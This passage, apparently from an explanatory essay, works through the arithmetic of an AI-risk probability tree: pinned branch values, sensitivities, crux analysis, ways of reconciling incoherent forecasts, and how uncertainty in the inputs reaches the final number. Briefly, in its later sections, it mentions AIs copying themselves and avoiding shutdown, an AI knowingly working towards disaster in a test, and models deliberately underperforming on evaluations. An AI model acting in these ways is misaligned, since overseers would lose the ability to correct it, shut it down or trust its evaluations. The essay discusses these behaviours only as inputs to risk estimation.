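She could also have reached 30% with the leniency slider from *It's dangerous to calculate p(doom) alone! Take this*. The slider accounts for routes to the outcome that the user hasn't listed. A leniency of about 0.148 on the single-AI branch raises its calculated value from 17.8% to 30%, and the root is again 15.2%. If she then raises the leaf to 90%, a pinned branch would stay at 30%, but with leniency the branch still responds to the change. Its calculated value rises to 23.8%, leniency raises this to 35.1%, and the root becomes 17.3%.

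| Treatment of the single-AI branch | Root with the original leaves | Root after the leaf rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| No override | 10.1% | 12.6% |
| Pin at 30% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Leniency of 0.148 | 15.2% | 17.3% |

The right choice depends on why she wanted 30%. The 17.3% figure is justified if she thought the map was missing routes, and keeping the pin is justified if she distrusted the leaves. If she pinned the branch only to save time, and has since thought properly about the leaves, she should release it and accept 12.6%. The map records only the number 30%, so she should also note her reason for the pin, which will be more useful to her in a few months than the number itself.

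### Which inputs still matter?

The sensitivity of an input is how much the root moves for a small change in that input, with the others held fixed. Herrington's map calculates it as the derivative of the root with respect to each value the user has set. A sensitivity of 0.2 means that raising the input by one percentage point raises the root by 0.2 points.

The sensitivity to a risk is the product of the weights on the path to it, by the same reasoning as for the pin. The sensitivity to a weight is different, because adding probability to one branch takes it from the other:

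sensitivity to a weight = product of the weights above the split × (risk of this branch − risk of the other branch)

Safety engineers have used this quantity for decades. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, call it Birnbaum's measure, after the professor who proposed it in 1969 for fault trees, which show how component failures could combine to cause an accident. They use the law of total probability to derive it as the probability of the accident when a component has failed minus the probability when it hasn't.

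Here are the worked tree's sensitivities before and after the user pins the single-AI branch at 30%, with the leaves at their original values.

| Input | Value | Sensitivity before the pin | Sensitivity after the pin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of AI-driven worlds | 60% | 0.135 | 0.22 |
| Weight of a single AI | 70% | 0.047 | 0.12 |
| Weight of an internal model | 80% | 0.067 | 0 |
| Weight of expecting the catastrophe | 25% | 0.175 | 0 |
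| Risk if AI doesn't worsen the danger | 2% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Risk from several AIs | 10% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Risk with no internal model | 5% | 0.084 | 0 |
| Risk if the AI expects the catastrophe | 60% | 0.084 | 0 |
| Risk if it has a model but doesn't expect it | 8% | 0.252 | 0 |
| Pinned risk of the single-AI branch | 30% | – | 0.42 |

The zeros are expected, but the pin also changes the sensitivities above it, which is more surprising. Before the pin, the weight of a single AI mattered very little, because the user thought a single AI (17.8%) only somewhat more dangerous than several (10%), and 0.6 × 7.8% is about 0.047. The pin raises the risk from a single AI to 30%, so the sensitivity rises to 0.6 × 20%, or 0.12. The user hasn't changed that weight, but an error in it now moves the final estimate more than twice as far. The risks in the other branches keep their old sensitivities, because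 the weights on the paths to them haven't changed.

A lower pin can reverse the effect of the branch's weight. If she had pinned the single-AI branch at 5%, below the 10% for several AIs, the sensitivity to its weight would be −0.03, so putting more probability on a single AI would reduce her total. At a pin of exactly 10%, the weight would make no difference.

Sensitivities are a poor guide to where the risk comes from. Before the pin, the largest sensitivity is to the risk in worlds where AI doesn't worsen the danger, which contributes less than one point to the root. That sensitivity is high because 40% of the probability is in that leaf, but raising the leaf's risk by one point means going from 2% to 3%, a much bigger change of mind than a one-point change to the 60% leaf. Haugen and Rausand note a related weakness of Birnbaum's measure, which doesn't depend on the probability of the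 event it describes. They also give a measure called improvement potential, which multiplies the sensitivity by that probability and shows how far the total would fall if the event could never happen. For the risk at a leaf, this equals the leaf's contribution to the root, which is 5.04 points for the AI that expects the catastrophe and 0.8 for the worlds where AI doesn't worsen the danger.

They suggest starting a large analysis with rough estimates, calculating the sensitivities, and then spending most of the time on good data for the events that matter most. This is sensible for an ordinary tree, but in a pinned tree, following it would lead the user to ignore all five inputs under the pin, including the leaf that contributed half of her original total. She should calculate the sensitivities with the pin released before deciding what to research. Sensitivities can also be zero without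 a pin. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli built a network for the risk of humanitarian disasters with 183 inputs, and 30 of them had no effect on the probability they were examining. Those zeros came from the network's structure and the question they asked, not from a user's choice to fix a value.

If a split has more than two branches, the formula for weights needs an extra assumption about where the added probability comes from. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli shrink the other branches in proportion to their weights. For example, if three branches have weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the user raises the first to 60%, the others fall to 24% and 16%. Herrington's map doesn't need this assumption because every split on it has two branches.

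### The same change in a chain

In a chain, the final probability P is the product of the probabilities of the steps. The sensitivity to a step with probability p is the product of the other steps' probabilities, which equals P/p. For example, if three steps have probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%, P is 9% and the sensitivities are 0.1, 0.18 and 0.45. Lecture notes from NTNU, a Norwegian university, derive the same formula for machines that work only if every component works. The least reliable component has the highest sensitivity.

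The user's estimate depends most heavily on the step she thinks least likely to happen. That step is the "weakest link" in the chain towards catastrophe, much as a machine's weakest link is the component most likely to fail, where an improvement helps the most. If she gave the last step 20% but should have given it 30%, the total rises from 9% to 13.5%. The same ten-point error in the first step would move the total by only one point.

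Pinning part of a chain also has a larger proportional effect than pinning a branch in a mixture tree. The user's pin raised the single-AI branch by 69%, from 17.8% to 30%, but raised the root by only 51%, because the other branches stayed the same. A chain's final probability is the product of its steps, so replacing the product of the first two steps with a number 69% higher would also raise the final probability by 69%.

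### Finding where two people disagree

The map's crux analysis uses the same arithmetic to compare two people, A and B. It replaces A's value for one input with B's and calculates how far A's root moves towards B's. A green bar shows this movement, and an amber bar shows how far B's root would move towards A's if B adopted A's value.

In Herrington's example, A puts the risk from several AIs at 10% and B puts it at 15%. If B persuaded A, A's root would move 2.2 points towards B's, and if A persuaded B, B's root would move 2.4 points towards A's. The root moves by the change in a leaf's risk multiplied by that leaf's weight, so we can find the weights by dividing each shift by the five-point difference. A must put about 0.44 of the probability on the danger coming from several AIs, and B about 0.48. The user in the worked tree puts only 0.18 there, so changing her risk estimate by the same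 five points would move her root by 0.9 points.

For a single input, the length of a bar is the difference between the two people's values times the input's sensitivity in the tree of the person changing their mind. Even an input with a high sensitivity isn't a crux if both people give it the same value. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, use a similar idea to study forecasts by language models. If every forecast of whether an airline will go bankrupt assumed the same cash position, they wouldn't count the cash position as a crux. They also asked models to name the cruxes in advance, and found that the answers were a worse match than a random shuffle for the points on which the forecasts later differed. People may be better than language models at anticipating their cruxes, but it seems safer to compare two people's completed trees than to ask them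 what they think they disagree about.

### Why the bars don't add up

The green bars often don't add up to the whole gap between two people's estimates. Suppose a colleague agrees with the user's original, unpinned tree except about an AI that expects the catastrophe. The colleague thinks such an AI is more likely (50% instead of 25%, given an internal model) and more dangerous (90% instead of 60%). The colleague's root is then 19.5%, 9.4 points above the user's 10.1%.

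| Value exchanged | Rise in the user's root (green) | Fall in the colleague's root (amber) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight: 25% or 50% | 4.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Risk: 60% or 90% | 2.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Sum of the two bars | 6.9 points | 11.9 points |
| Actual gap | 9.4 points | 9.4 points |

Added together, the green bars fall 2.5 points short of the gap and the amber bars exceed it by 2.5 points, because the tree multiplies the weight by the risk. Putting more weight on a leaf matters more if the leaf is very dangerous, so 2.5 points of the gap exist only because the colleague differs from the user on both inputs. Neither green bar includes this joint effect, because each changes one input while the other stays at the user's value. Both amber bars include it, so adding them counts it twice.

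Borgonovo and Smith (2012), in *A Study of Interactions in the Risk Assessment of Complex Engineering Systems*, show that a change in the result of any formula of this kind splits exactly into the separate effects of the inputs and their joint effects, called interactions. This holds whenever the result varies in a straight line with each input while the others stay fixed. They tested their method on NASA's model of a lunar mission and found that managers who ignored interactions could focus on the wrong components.

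Nine inputs, as on the map, can have up to 511 separate and joint effects. *A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (2009) gives a shortcut that works by changing one input at a time. Starting from the first set of values and changing an input gives its separate effect (the green bar). Starting from the second set and changing the input back gives its total effect, including every interaction it takes part in (the amber bar). Subtracting the separate effect from the total effect gives the interactions, which are 6.9 − 4.4 = 2.5 points for the weight and 5.0 − 2.5 = 2.5 points for the risk. The map's users can therefore compare an input's two bars to see how much it depends on the rest of a disagreement. If the bars are nearly the same length, the interactions roughly cancel or hardly matter. If the lengths are very different, the two people would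 do better to discuss that input together with the others on its path.

The bars do add up if two people agree on every weight and differ only about the risks at the leaves. There are then no interactions, because the tree adds the leaves' contributions and never multiplies one leaf's risk by another's. Interactions also matter less when the disagreements are small. If the colleague's two differences were a tenth as large, each green bar would be a tenth as long, but the interaction would be a hundredth as large, about 0.03 points.

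### Agreement that widens the gap

Some bars point to the left, meaning that agreeing on that input would push the totals further apart. Herrington gives the case of someone who is more pessimistic than another person about everything except one node. If the pessimist adopts the other person's value for that node, they become more pessimistic still, and an optimist can likewise become more optimistic. Suppose the user, whose total is 10.1%, compares her tree with that of a sceptic whose total is 5% but who puts the risk from several AIs at 20%, where she puts it at 10%. If the sceptic persuades her to use 20%, her total rises to 11.9%, and the gap between their totals grows from 5.1 to 6.9 points.

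This isn't a fault in the analysis. The sceptic may well be right about several AIs, and it would be strange for the user to reject a good argument because it moved their totals further apart. So a shrinking gap is a bad measure of whether a conversation is going well.

Two people with the same total can even end up with different totals when one adopts the other's weights. Someone who reverses the user's opinions about the AI-driven branch would put 30% on a single AI and 70% on several, with risks of 10% and 17.8% respectively. Their total would also be 10.1%. If either person adopted the other's weights but kept their own risks, their total would fall to 8.2%, because each had put most of the probability on the branch they considered more dangerous.

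Pins make crux analysis harder to read. If the user pins the single-AI branch at 30% and her colleague pins nothing, exchanging values below the pin can't move her root, so her green bars there are empty while the colleague's amber bars are as long as before. Her empty bars don't mean that nothing below the branch could change her mind. She can still compare her 30% with the colleague's calculated value for the same branch, 40.2%. Adopting it would raise her root by 0.42 × 10.2, or 4.3 points. She has to release the pin to find out where the difference between the two branch values comes from.

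The analysis also assumes that one person has already persuaded the other, which in practice is the hard part. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used "crux" more strictly, to mean a question about the near future whose answer is expected to change people's estimates. One of the best cruxes they found was whether evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI could do things like copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. They calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants, one worried about AI and one sceptical, from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. In the invented example, adopting the colleague's weight closes 46% of the gap, but only because the calculation assumes that the two people have come to agree on that weight.

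## What should give way when a pinned value contradicts the branches below it?

A user who pins the single-AI branch at 30% when her leaves give 17.8% has two different estimates of the same probability. She can't coherently keep both, but coherence alone doesn't determine which one to drop. The right response depends partly on what she meant by pinning the branch, because people pin branches to express several different changes of mind.

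### Four operations that look alike

Suppose she has become more worried about worlds where AI worsens the danger. In the worked tree, that branch has a weight of 60% and a calculated risk of 15.5%. The risk in other worlds is 2%, which makes the risk at the root 10.1%. She could respond in four ways.

| Operation | Question | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Override the branch risk | What if the risk in AI-driven worlds is 30%? | 18.8% |
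| Condition on the branch | What if we learn that we are in an AI-driven world? | 15.5% |
| Apply Jeffrey's rule | What if we become 80% sure that we are in one? | 12.8% |
| Intervene | What if somebody makes the world AI-driven? | Not in the tree |

Overriding changes the branch risk and keeps the weight, so the root is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 2%. Conditioning raises the weight to 100% and keeps the branch risk. *Map of AI futures* does this when someone clicks on a node. Someone who pins the branch at 30% because she now feels certain that AI worsens the danger should condition instead, because overriding gives her a higher total than her certainty justifies.

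Evidence seldom makes anyone certain, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for the cases where it doesn't. If new evidence changes the probability of A to c, the new probability of the catastrophe E is:

new P(E) = c × P(E|A) + (1 − c) × P(E|not A)

With c at 80%, this gives 0.8 × 15.46% + 0.2 × 2% = 12.8%. The rule assumes that the evidence bears only on which branch we are in. If the evidence also changes her estimate of how dangerous AI-driven worlds are, she has to revise the branch risk as well.

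Jeffrey's rule takes the 80% as given. The computer scientist Judea Pearl preferred to describe the strength of the evidence and calculate the new probability from that, a method called virtual evidence. Pan, Peng and Ding, who compare ways of updating on uncertain evidence, describe its input as a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if A is true divided by its probability if A is false. Moving from 60% to 80% raises the odds of A from 1.5 to 4. A report 2.67 times as likely in AI-driven worlds as in others would have that effect, and the root would again be 12.8%.

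The two methods give different results when a second, independent report of the same strength arrives. Virtual evidence multiplies the odds by 2.67 again, which takes the weight to 91% and the root to 14.3%. Under Jeffrey's rule, entering "80%" a second time changes nothing. Jacobs and Stein (2023), in *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming*, warn that the two approaches agree on single tests but "may disagree wildly on multiple tests".

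They can also disagree about a single number if its meaning is unclear. *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind* (Jacobs, 2019) describes Jeffrey's rule as correcting a belief and Pearl's method as improving one. If 80% is her opinion after weighing everything, it should replace the 60%. If it describes a report that favours A by 80 to 20, the odds should quadruple, which gives 86% and a root of 13.5%. If a slider is labelled only "probability", she has to guess which kind of number to enter.

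Intervening on A means making A true, rather than finding out that it is true. Pearl writes the probability of E under this intervention as P(E|do(A)). A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 50% chance of intense rivalry between great powers, and that AI worsens the danger in 90% of worlds with such rivalry and 30% of worlds without it. That makes 60% overall, as in the worked tree. Suppose also that the risk in those AI-driven worlds is 19% with rivalry and 5% without. If we learn that we are in an AI-driven world, the probability of rivalry rises to 75%, and the risk is 15.5%. But if someone makes the world AI-driven by means unrelated to rivalry, the probability of rivalry stays at 50%, and the risk is only 12%. The worked tree has no node for rivalry, so we couldn't calculate the 12% from it. This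 is a problem for anyone using such a tree to compare policies, because policies are interventions.

### Evidence should move the other nodes too

Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence both start from a change at one node, but evidence usually bears on several. Suppose evaluators report that an AI knowingly worked towards a disaster in a test. The user thinks this report is three times as likely on the leaf where the danger comes from a single AI that expects the catastrophe as on any other leaf. By Bayes' theorem, she should triple that leaf's weight and then scale all the weights down so that they add up to 1.

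This changes all four branch weights. The chance that an AI with an internal model expects the catastrophe rises from 25% to 50%. The chance of an internal model rises from 80% to 86%, the chance of a single AI from 70% to 77%, and the chance of an AI-driven world from 60% to 66%. The root rises from 10.1% to 17.3%, even though she hasn't changed the risk at any leaf.

Herrington's map passes values upwards only. If she moves the slider for "expects the catastrophe" to 50%, the other three weights stay where they were and the root comes out at 14.4%. She has to work out the other changes herself. Software for Bayesian networks works them out automatically, because it spreads evidence in every direction.

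None of this applies to the pin at 30%, because a pin is a second estimate of how dangerous one set of worlds is, not a response to evidence about which world we are in.

### Are there really two judgments?

A pin doesn't conflict with the leaves below it if the user never set them. If she pinned the branch because she had no view on internal models, and the leaves are still at their default of 50%, then the calculated value of 50% isn't anybody's belief and should get no weight against a considered pin. She has declined to answer some of the questions, which *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2008) treats as normal. Its method for combining forecasts lets each expert choose which events to assess.

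In the worked tree, though, she chose every number. She can release the pin if she trusts the leaves more. If she keeps it, she has to explain which of the five numbers below it are wrong, because at least one must be. Raising the chance that the AI expects the catastrophe from 25% to 54% would be enough to remove the contradiction. So would raising the risk from an AI that has a model but doesn't expect the catastrophe from 8% to 28%. If she finds neither change believable, and can't think of a more plausible combination of smaller ones, she has a reason to doubt the 30%.

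A third possibility is that she overlooked a route to catastrophe inside one of the leaves. No branch can be missing, because every split is between a statement and its negation, so the leaves cover all the worlds. But when she gave 8% to the AI that doesn't expect a catastrophe, she may have been thinking about mistakes by the AI and forgotten that one country might start a war to stop another from building it. If so, her 30% included a risk that her leaves left out, and she should raise the 8%. This is the best outcome of a contradiction, because she learns something as well as making her tree coherent.

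### Splitting the difference

She may look for a missing route, find none, and still partly believe both numbers. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed in 1954 that people in this position "sacrifice the unsure opinion to the sure ones", and complained that no theory he knew of made "sure" and "unsure" less vague. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) quote his complaint in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* and try to answer it.

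Lindley and colleagues compare a forecaster to a surveyor, whose measurements of angles and distances never quite fit together because each contains some error. The surveyor uses the laws of geometry to find the values that fit best. Lindley and colleagues likewise treat stated probabilities as imperfect measurements of an underlying coherent opinion. For example, when one of the three estimated the probabilities of another's possible causes of death, they added up to 95% instead of 100%.

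The simplest compromise for the pinned branch is to average the two answers. Averaging in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), makes sense because a one-percentage-point error matters much more at 2% than at 50%. The log-odds are −0.85 for 30% and −1.53 for 17.8%. Their average is −1.19, which corresponds to a probability of about 23%.

Equal weights imply that she trusts both answers equally. Lindley and colleagues derive the weights from the likely errors instead. Suppose q is the direct estimate of a branch, the branch splits in two with risks r₁ and r₂, and w is the weight of the first. If all four numbers have independent errors of the same typical size, then approximately:

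reconciled value = q + (w × r₁ + (1 − w) × r₂ − q) / (1 + w² + (1 − w)² + (r₁ − r₂)²)

For the single-AI branch, q is 30%, r₁ and r₂ are 21% and 5%, and w is 80%. The reconciled value is 22.8%, very close to the log-odds average. The calculated value gets more weight than the pin (59% versus 41%) because it combines several numbers whose errors partly cancel.

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful when one person makes all the estimates in one sitting. Lindley and colleagues tested it on an invented forecast of an American energy crisis, in which the direct estimate was 70% and the estimates of the parts implied 65%. The reconciled value was 67%. With independent errors, it was three times as precise as the direct estimate, where precision is the inverse of the variance. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, it was still 67% but only 1.5 times as precise. So the reconciled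 value is fairly robust to correlated errors, but the gain in precision depends heavily on independence. If the user underestimates the danger from AI everywhere, her direct estimate and the one implied by the branches will both be too low, and averaging them won't correct the bias.

She may also be surer of one answer than the other. Lindley and colleagues asked for a range around each estimate and weighted the estimate in inverse proportion to the square of the range's width. If she would put 25–35% around the pin and 8–28% around the calculated value, the pin gets four times the weight and the reconciled value is 27.6%. This is a rough definition of Savage's "sure", since an overconfident person will give narrow ranges for bad estimates.

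Whichever value she chooses, the leaves still have to match it. She can make them match by multiplying the odds at all three leaves under the branch by the same factor. A factor of 1.6 raises the risks from 60%, 8% and 5% to about 71%, 12% and 8%, which brings the branch to 23%. She can then release the pin, and the root is 12.3%. Lindley and colleagues adjust the weights as well as the leaves. In the energy example, the chance of a crisis rose from 50% to 52% if solar power makes a breakthrough and from 80% to 82% if it doesn't, while the chance of the breakthrough fell from 50% to 49%.

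All this concerns the user's own beliefs. Lindley and colleagues have a separate method for interpreting someone else's forecast. In their example, a meteorologist always says 60% before a wet day and 40% before a dry one, so anyone who knows this can be certain of rain on hearing "60%". The method requires knowing how a forecaster's numbers relate to what happens, and nobody has such a record for existential catastrophes.

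### The nearest coherent set

Later researchers dropped the idea of an underlying true opinion and looked for the smallest change that would make a set of forecasts coherent. Osherson and Vardi (2006) proposed this for panels of experts in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, and the blog post *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) calls the idea behind it "minimal mutilation". The smallest change is usually the one with the smallest sum of squares. For example, if someone gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% to four possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, the total is 120%. Subtracting five points from each gives the nearest coherent set.

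There is a mathematical argument for doing this. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) scores forecasts with penalties such as the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). It proves that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower total penalty however things turn out. If a set is already coherent, no other set can beat it in every outcome. Suppose someone gives 95% to heavy rain tomorrow and 55% to any rain at all. Giving 60% to heavy rain and 90% to any rain would result in a lower total penalty if it rains heavily (0.17 against 0.205), if it rains lightly (0.37 against 1.105) and if it stays dry (1.17 against 1.205).

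In the worked tree, the guaranteed improvement is tiny and applies only to the total penalty, not to each forecast. To calculate it, we need the probability of being in each kind of world and having the catastrophe there. The pin implies 12.6% for the single-AI branch (0.42 × 30%), while its three leaves contribute 5.04, 2.02 and 0.42 points, or 7.5 in all. The nearest coherent set closes this gap of 5.1 points by lowering the branch by 1.3 points and raising each leaf's contribution by the same amount. This reduces the total penalty on those four forecasts by 0.0007, whatever happens. But the root, which the user cares about most, falls from 15.2% to 13.9%, and that forecast will score worse than before if the catastrophe happens.

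The method also has an odd effect on the leaves.

| Treatment | Single-AI branch | AI expects the catastrophe | Has a model but doesn't expect it | No internal model | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the leaves | 17.8% | 60% | 8% | 5% | 10.1% |
| Average in log-odds | 23% | 71% | 12% | 8% | 12.3% |
| Nearest coherent set | 27% | 75% | 13% | 20% | 13.9% |
| Trust the pin | 30% | 80% | 19% | 12% | 15.2% |

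For the pin and the log-odds average, the leaf risks come from multiplying the odds at all three leaves by the same factor. The nearest coherent set raises the risk from an AI with no internal model from 5% to 20%, although nothing she believes supports that increase. The rise is so large because that leaf contributed very little, so an equal share of the gap changes it a lot. Measuring distance between other quantities would give a different nearest set.

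A group also has to choose whether to make each person's forecasts coherent and then average them, or to average first and then correct the result. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) shows that the answer can depend on which step comes first, and on whether the group does both at once.

### Does making forecasts coherent make them more accurate?

Experiments show gains from making probability judgments coherent, though on tasks quite unlike forecasting a catastrophe. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students about the chances of various kinds of weather. None of the students gave coherent estimates, but there were coherent forecasts close to their answers. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts statistics about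 four fictional tribes and asked how likely it was that a particular man belonged to each. Replacing the analysts' answers with the nearest coherent set cut their average error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the corrected answers across analysts brought the reduction to 61%.

When Mandel and colleagues ran the correction on random numbers, the average error fell from 0.33 to 0.21, about the same proportion as the analysts' 35%. The analysts' four probabilities typically added up to more than 150%, and scaling down numbers that are much too high brings them closer to the truth whether or not they reflect any knowledge. The pinned tree has no such obvious fault. Either 30% or 17.8% could be right, and we can't tell which by correcting the contradiction.

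Incoherence may be more useful as a sign of how much each forecaster knows. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) adjusted people's forecasts to make them coherent, then gave more weight to the people whose original forecasts had been more coherent. This improved on a simple average by up to 30%. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to conditional probabilities, the kind that trees use. Compared with equal weighting, weighting by coherence cut the group's error by up to 21.4% on general knowledge and up to 38.0% on problems with statistical evidence.

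Collins and colleagues also found that a strong enough preference for coherence can make a large group's answer worse. In the statistical task, this happened because four participants had answered 50% to every question, which was perfectly coherent but very inaccurate. A freshly reset map, with 50% in every field, is coherent in the same way.

On general-knowledge questions, coherence was a better sign of expertise when the related questions were far apart. People who see such questions together can make their answers agree without knowing more about the subject. This suggests that someone using a tree should write down an overall judgment of each branch before filling in the leaves or looking at the calculated value. If she sees the calculated 17.8% first, she may settle on a pin of 20%, and she will learn very little from the agreement.

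### When is a pin justified?

The best argument for pinning a value is that people sometimes know a whole better than its parts. An insurer may know how often houses in a town burn down without knowing how many of the fires come from wiring, cooking or arson. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so a user who pins a branch for this reason is assuming that she can judge the whole better than the parts. She may be right, but she needs some reason to think so besides finding the calculated number too low.

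Pinning a value is also an extreme form of what Lindley and colleagues call reconciliation. It gives all the weight to the direct estimate and none to the leaves, as if the direct estimate contained no error. Few people would claim that a direct estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is free of error.

It would be better for the map to show the root both with the pin (15.2%) and without it (10.1%) than to forbid pins, as Petillo's calculator does. Without pins, a user determined to get 30% for the branch can adjust the leaves until it reaches that value, and then nobody can tell that her original estimates gave 17.8%.

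## How does uncertainty about the inputs reach the final number?

So far the user has entered each number as if she were sure of it. She gave a 25% chance that an AI with an internal model would expect the catastrophe, but 20% or 30% might have seemed just as reasonable. The 10.1% at the root depends on nine guesses like that one. Herrington's map lets her enter a range around each estimate and then calculates a range for the root.

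### What a range means

Herrington and colleagues describe a range as how much a person's answer might vary from day to day. Someone who says 60% now might say 50% or 70% another time. A range can also show how much a person doesn't know. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who puts the chance that a model produces inaccurate information at 25–50% instead of 40%.

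The range of answers someone gives from day to day can differ a lot from the range she thinks further research could lead her to. She may say "60%" every day for years and still expect that a month of research would move her to 40% or 80%. The wider range is more useful in an AI-risk tree because it shows how much she could still learn.

The range of probabilities a person finds plausible makes no difference to a single bet. If 50%, 60% and 70% seem equally plausible to her, she should bet as if the probability were 60%. The range matters when she multiplies uncertain numbers together, or when she can find out more before acting.

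### Two ways to carry ranges upwards

Suppose she gives ranges to three inputs of the worked tree and leaves the other six fixed.

| Input | Value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of expecting the catastrophe | 25% | 15–35% |
| Risk if the AI expects it | 60% | 40–80% |
| Risk if it has a model but doesn't expect it | 8% | 4–12% |

The map's "worst case" mode treats the ends of each range as the lowest and highest possible values. For the internal-model branch, these give:

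- Lowest: 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 4% = 9.4%
- Highest: 0.35 × 80% + 0.65 × 12% = 35.8%

The branch has a weight of 0.336, and the rest of the tree contributes 3.0 points, so the root lies between 6.2% and 15.0%.

Setting every input to the low end of its range doesn't always give the lowest root. With these ranges, the risk in the single-AI branch runs from 8.5% to 29.6%, while the risk from several AIs is fixed at 10%. If she also let the weight on the single-AI branch range from 60% to 80%, both the lowest and the highest root would use 80%, because 8.5% is below the 10% risk from several AIs and 29.6% is above it.

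The "independent" mode treats the ends of each input's range as the 10th and 90th percentiles, so there is a one-in-five chance that the value lies outside the range. It fits a beta distribution to each range, draws a random value for each input and calculates the tree's final probability. It repeats this many times (Monte Carlo simulation) and uses the 10th and 90th percentiles of the results as the range for the final probability.

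A beta distribution suits probabilities because it never goes below 0 or above 1. A lognormal distribution can go above 1, and discarding those values lowers its average. *Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis* (Collier and Reistle, 2024) gives an example in which the average falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

For the three ranges above, the independent mode gives about 13–29% for the internal-model branch and about 7.5–12.7% for the root. Both output ranges are narrower than in the worst case because independent inputs are rarely all low or all high at once. The chance that all three fall below their 10th percentiles is one in a thousand.

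If a user switches modes without changing her ranges, the ranges mean something different. For example, if 40% and 80% were the lowest and highest values she thought possible, they are too far apart to be her 10th and 90th percentiles. Neither mode can correct badly chosen ranges, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the warning "garbage in, garbage out" to Monte Carlo simulation.

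### Which range is worth narrowing?

The map's "uncertainty reduction" feature shows how much the range at the root would shrink if the user became surer of one input. In the worst-case mode, the range at her root is 8.9 points wide. Fixing the weight on the AI expecting the catastrophe at 25% would narrow it by 3.5 points. Fixing the risk from an AI that expects the catastrophe would narrow it by 3.4, and fixing the risk from one that doesn't would narrow it by 2.0.

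In this example, the reduction equals the input's sensitivity multiplied by the width of its range. Ranking these inputs by sensitivity alone would give a different order. The last of the three has the highest sensitivity, but its range is only eight points wide, so there is little left to learn about it.

Sometimes no single input accounts for most of the uncertainty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied a similar analysis to nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model had four risk factors, and all four contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total.

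Pinning a branch can completely hide uncertainty. If the user pins the single-AI branch at 30% without a range, the root becomes exactly 15.2%, because all three of her ranges lie below the pin and no longer affect the result. The estimate then looks certain, even though she pinned the branch because she doubted the numbers under it. Giving the pinned value a range of 25–35% would give the root a range of 13.1–17.3%, which better reflects her uncertainty.

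She can also check the pin against her ranges. In the worst case they allow, the single-AI branch reaches only 29.6%, so no combination of values she considers possible gives 30%. Before keeping the pin, she should widen at least one range or give a range to an input she had left fixed.

### Errors that move together

The independent mode assumes that being wrong about one input tells the user nothing about whether she is wrong about another. Consider a chain of two steps whose probabilities are each equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. If they vary independently, the product is equally likely to be 0.04, 0.16, 0.16 or 0.64, and the average is 0.25. If they are always both low or both high, the product is 0.04 or 0.64, and the average is 0.34. The general rule is:

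average of the product = product of the averages + covariance

The covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together, is 0.09 here. Collier and Reistle give a fault-tree example in which two components must both fail, each with an average failure probability of 0.10. If the errors are independent, the average probability that both fail is 0.01. If the components are so similar that any error about one applies equally to the other, the average is 0.026.

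Sometimes nobody knows how the errors are related. A report by Tucker, Ginzburg, Oberkampf and others reviews methods for this situation, including calculating bounds. In the two-step chain, the average must lie between 0.16 and 0.34 however the errors are related. It is lowest when one step is high whenever the other is low.

In a mixture tree, shared errors matter most when they affect both a branch's weight and its risk. Suppose the weight of "expects the catastrophe" and the risk on that leaf are equally likely to be both at the low ends of their ranges or both at the high ends. The average risk in the internal-model branch then rises from 21% to 23%, but the root rises by only 0.7 percentage points.

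The effect on the spread is larger. If all three of her errors moved together perfectly, the 10th and 90th percentiles for the branch would be 9.4% and 35.8%, the same as in the worst-case mode. Herrington and colleagues generally recommend the independent mode as "better", and it would be if the errors were unrelated. If they are partly related, tending to be all too low or all too high, the right range lies between the ranges from the two modes, so both are worth looking at.

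AI-risk estimates have several plausible shared causes of error:

- **How capable AI becomes.** As Herrington defines the branches, a single dominant AI may be one that can neutralise all the others, and an AI with an internal model must understand the consequences of its actions. Someone who underestimates future AI will probably put too little weight on both, and may also put the risk too low.
- **Whether tests reveal what AI can do.** *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that evaluators may miss a model's abilities, either because they don't try hard enough or because the model deliberately performs badly. This would make every estimate based on the tests too low, and the paper expects it to matter more than any other input.
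- **The user's general outlook.** An optimist may lean the same way on every question.

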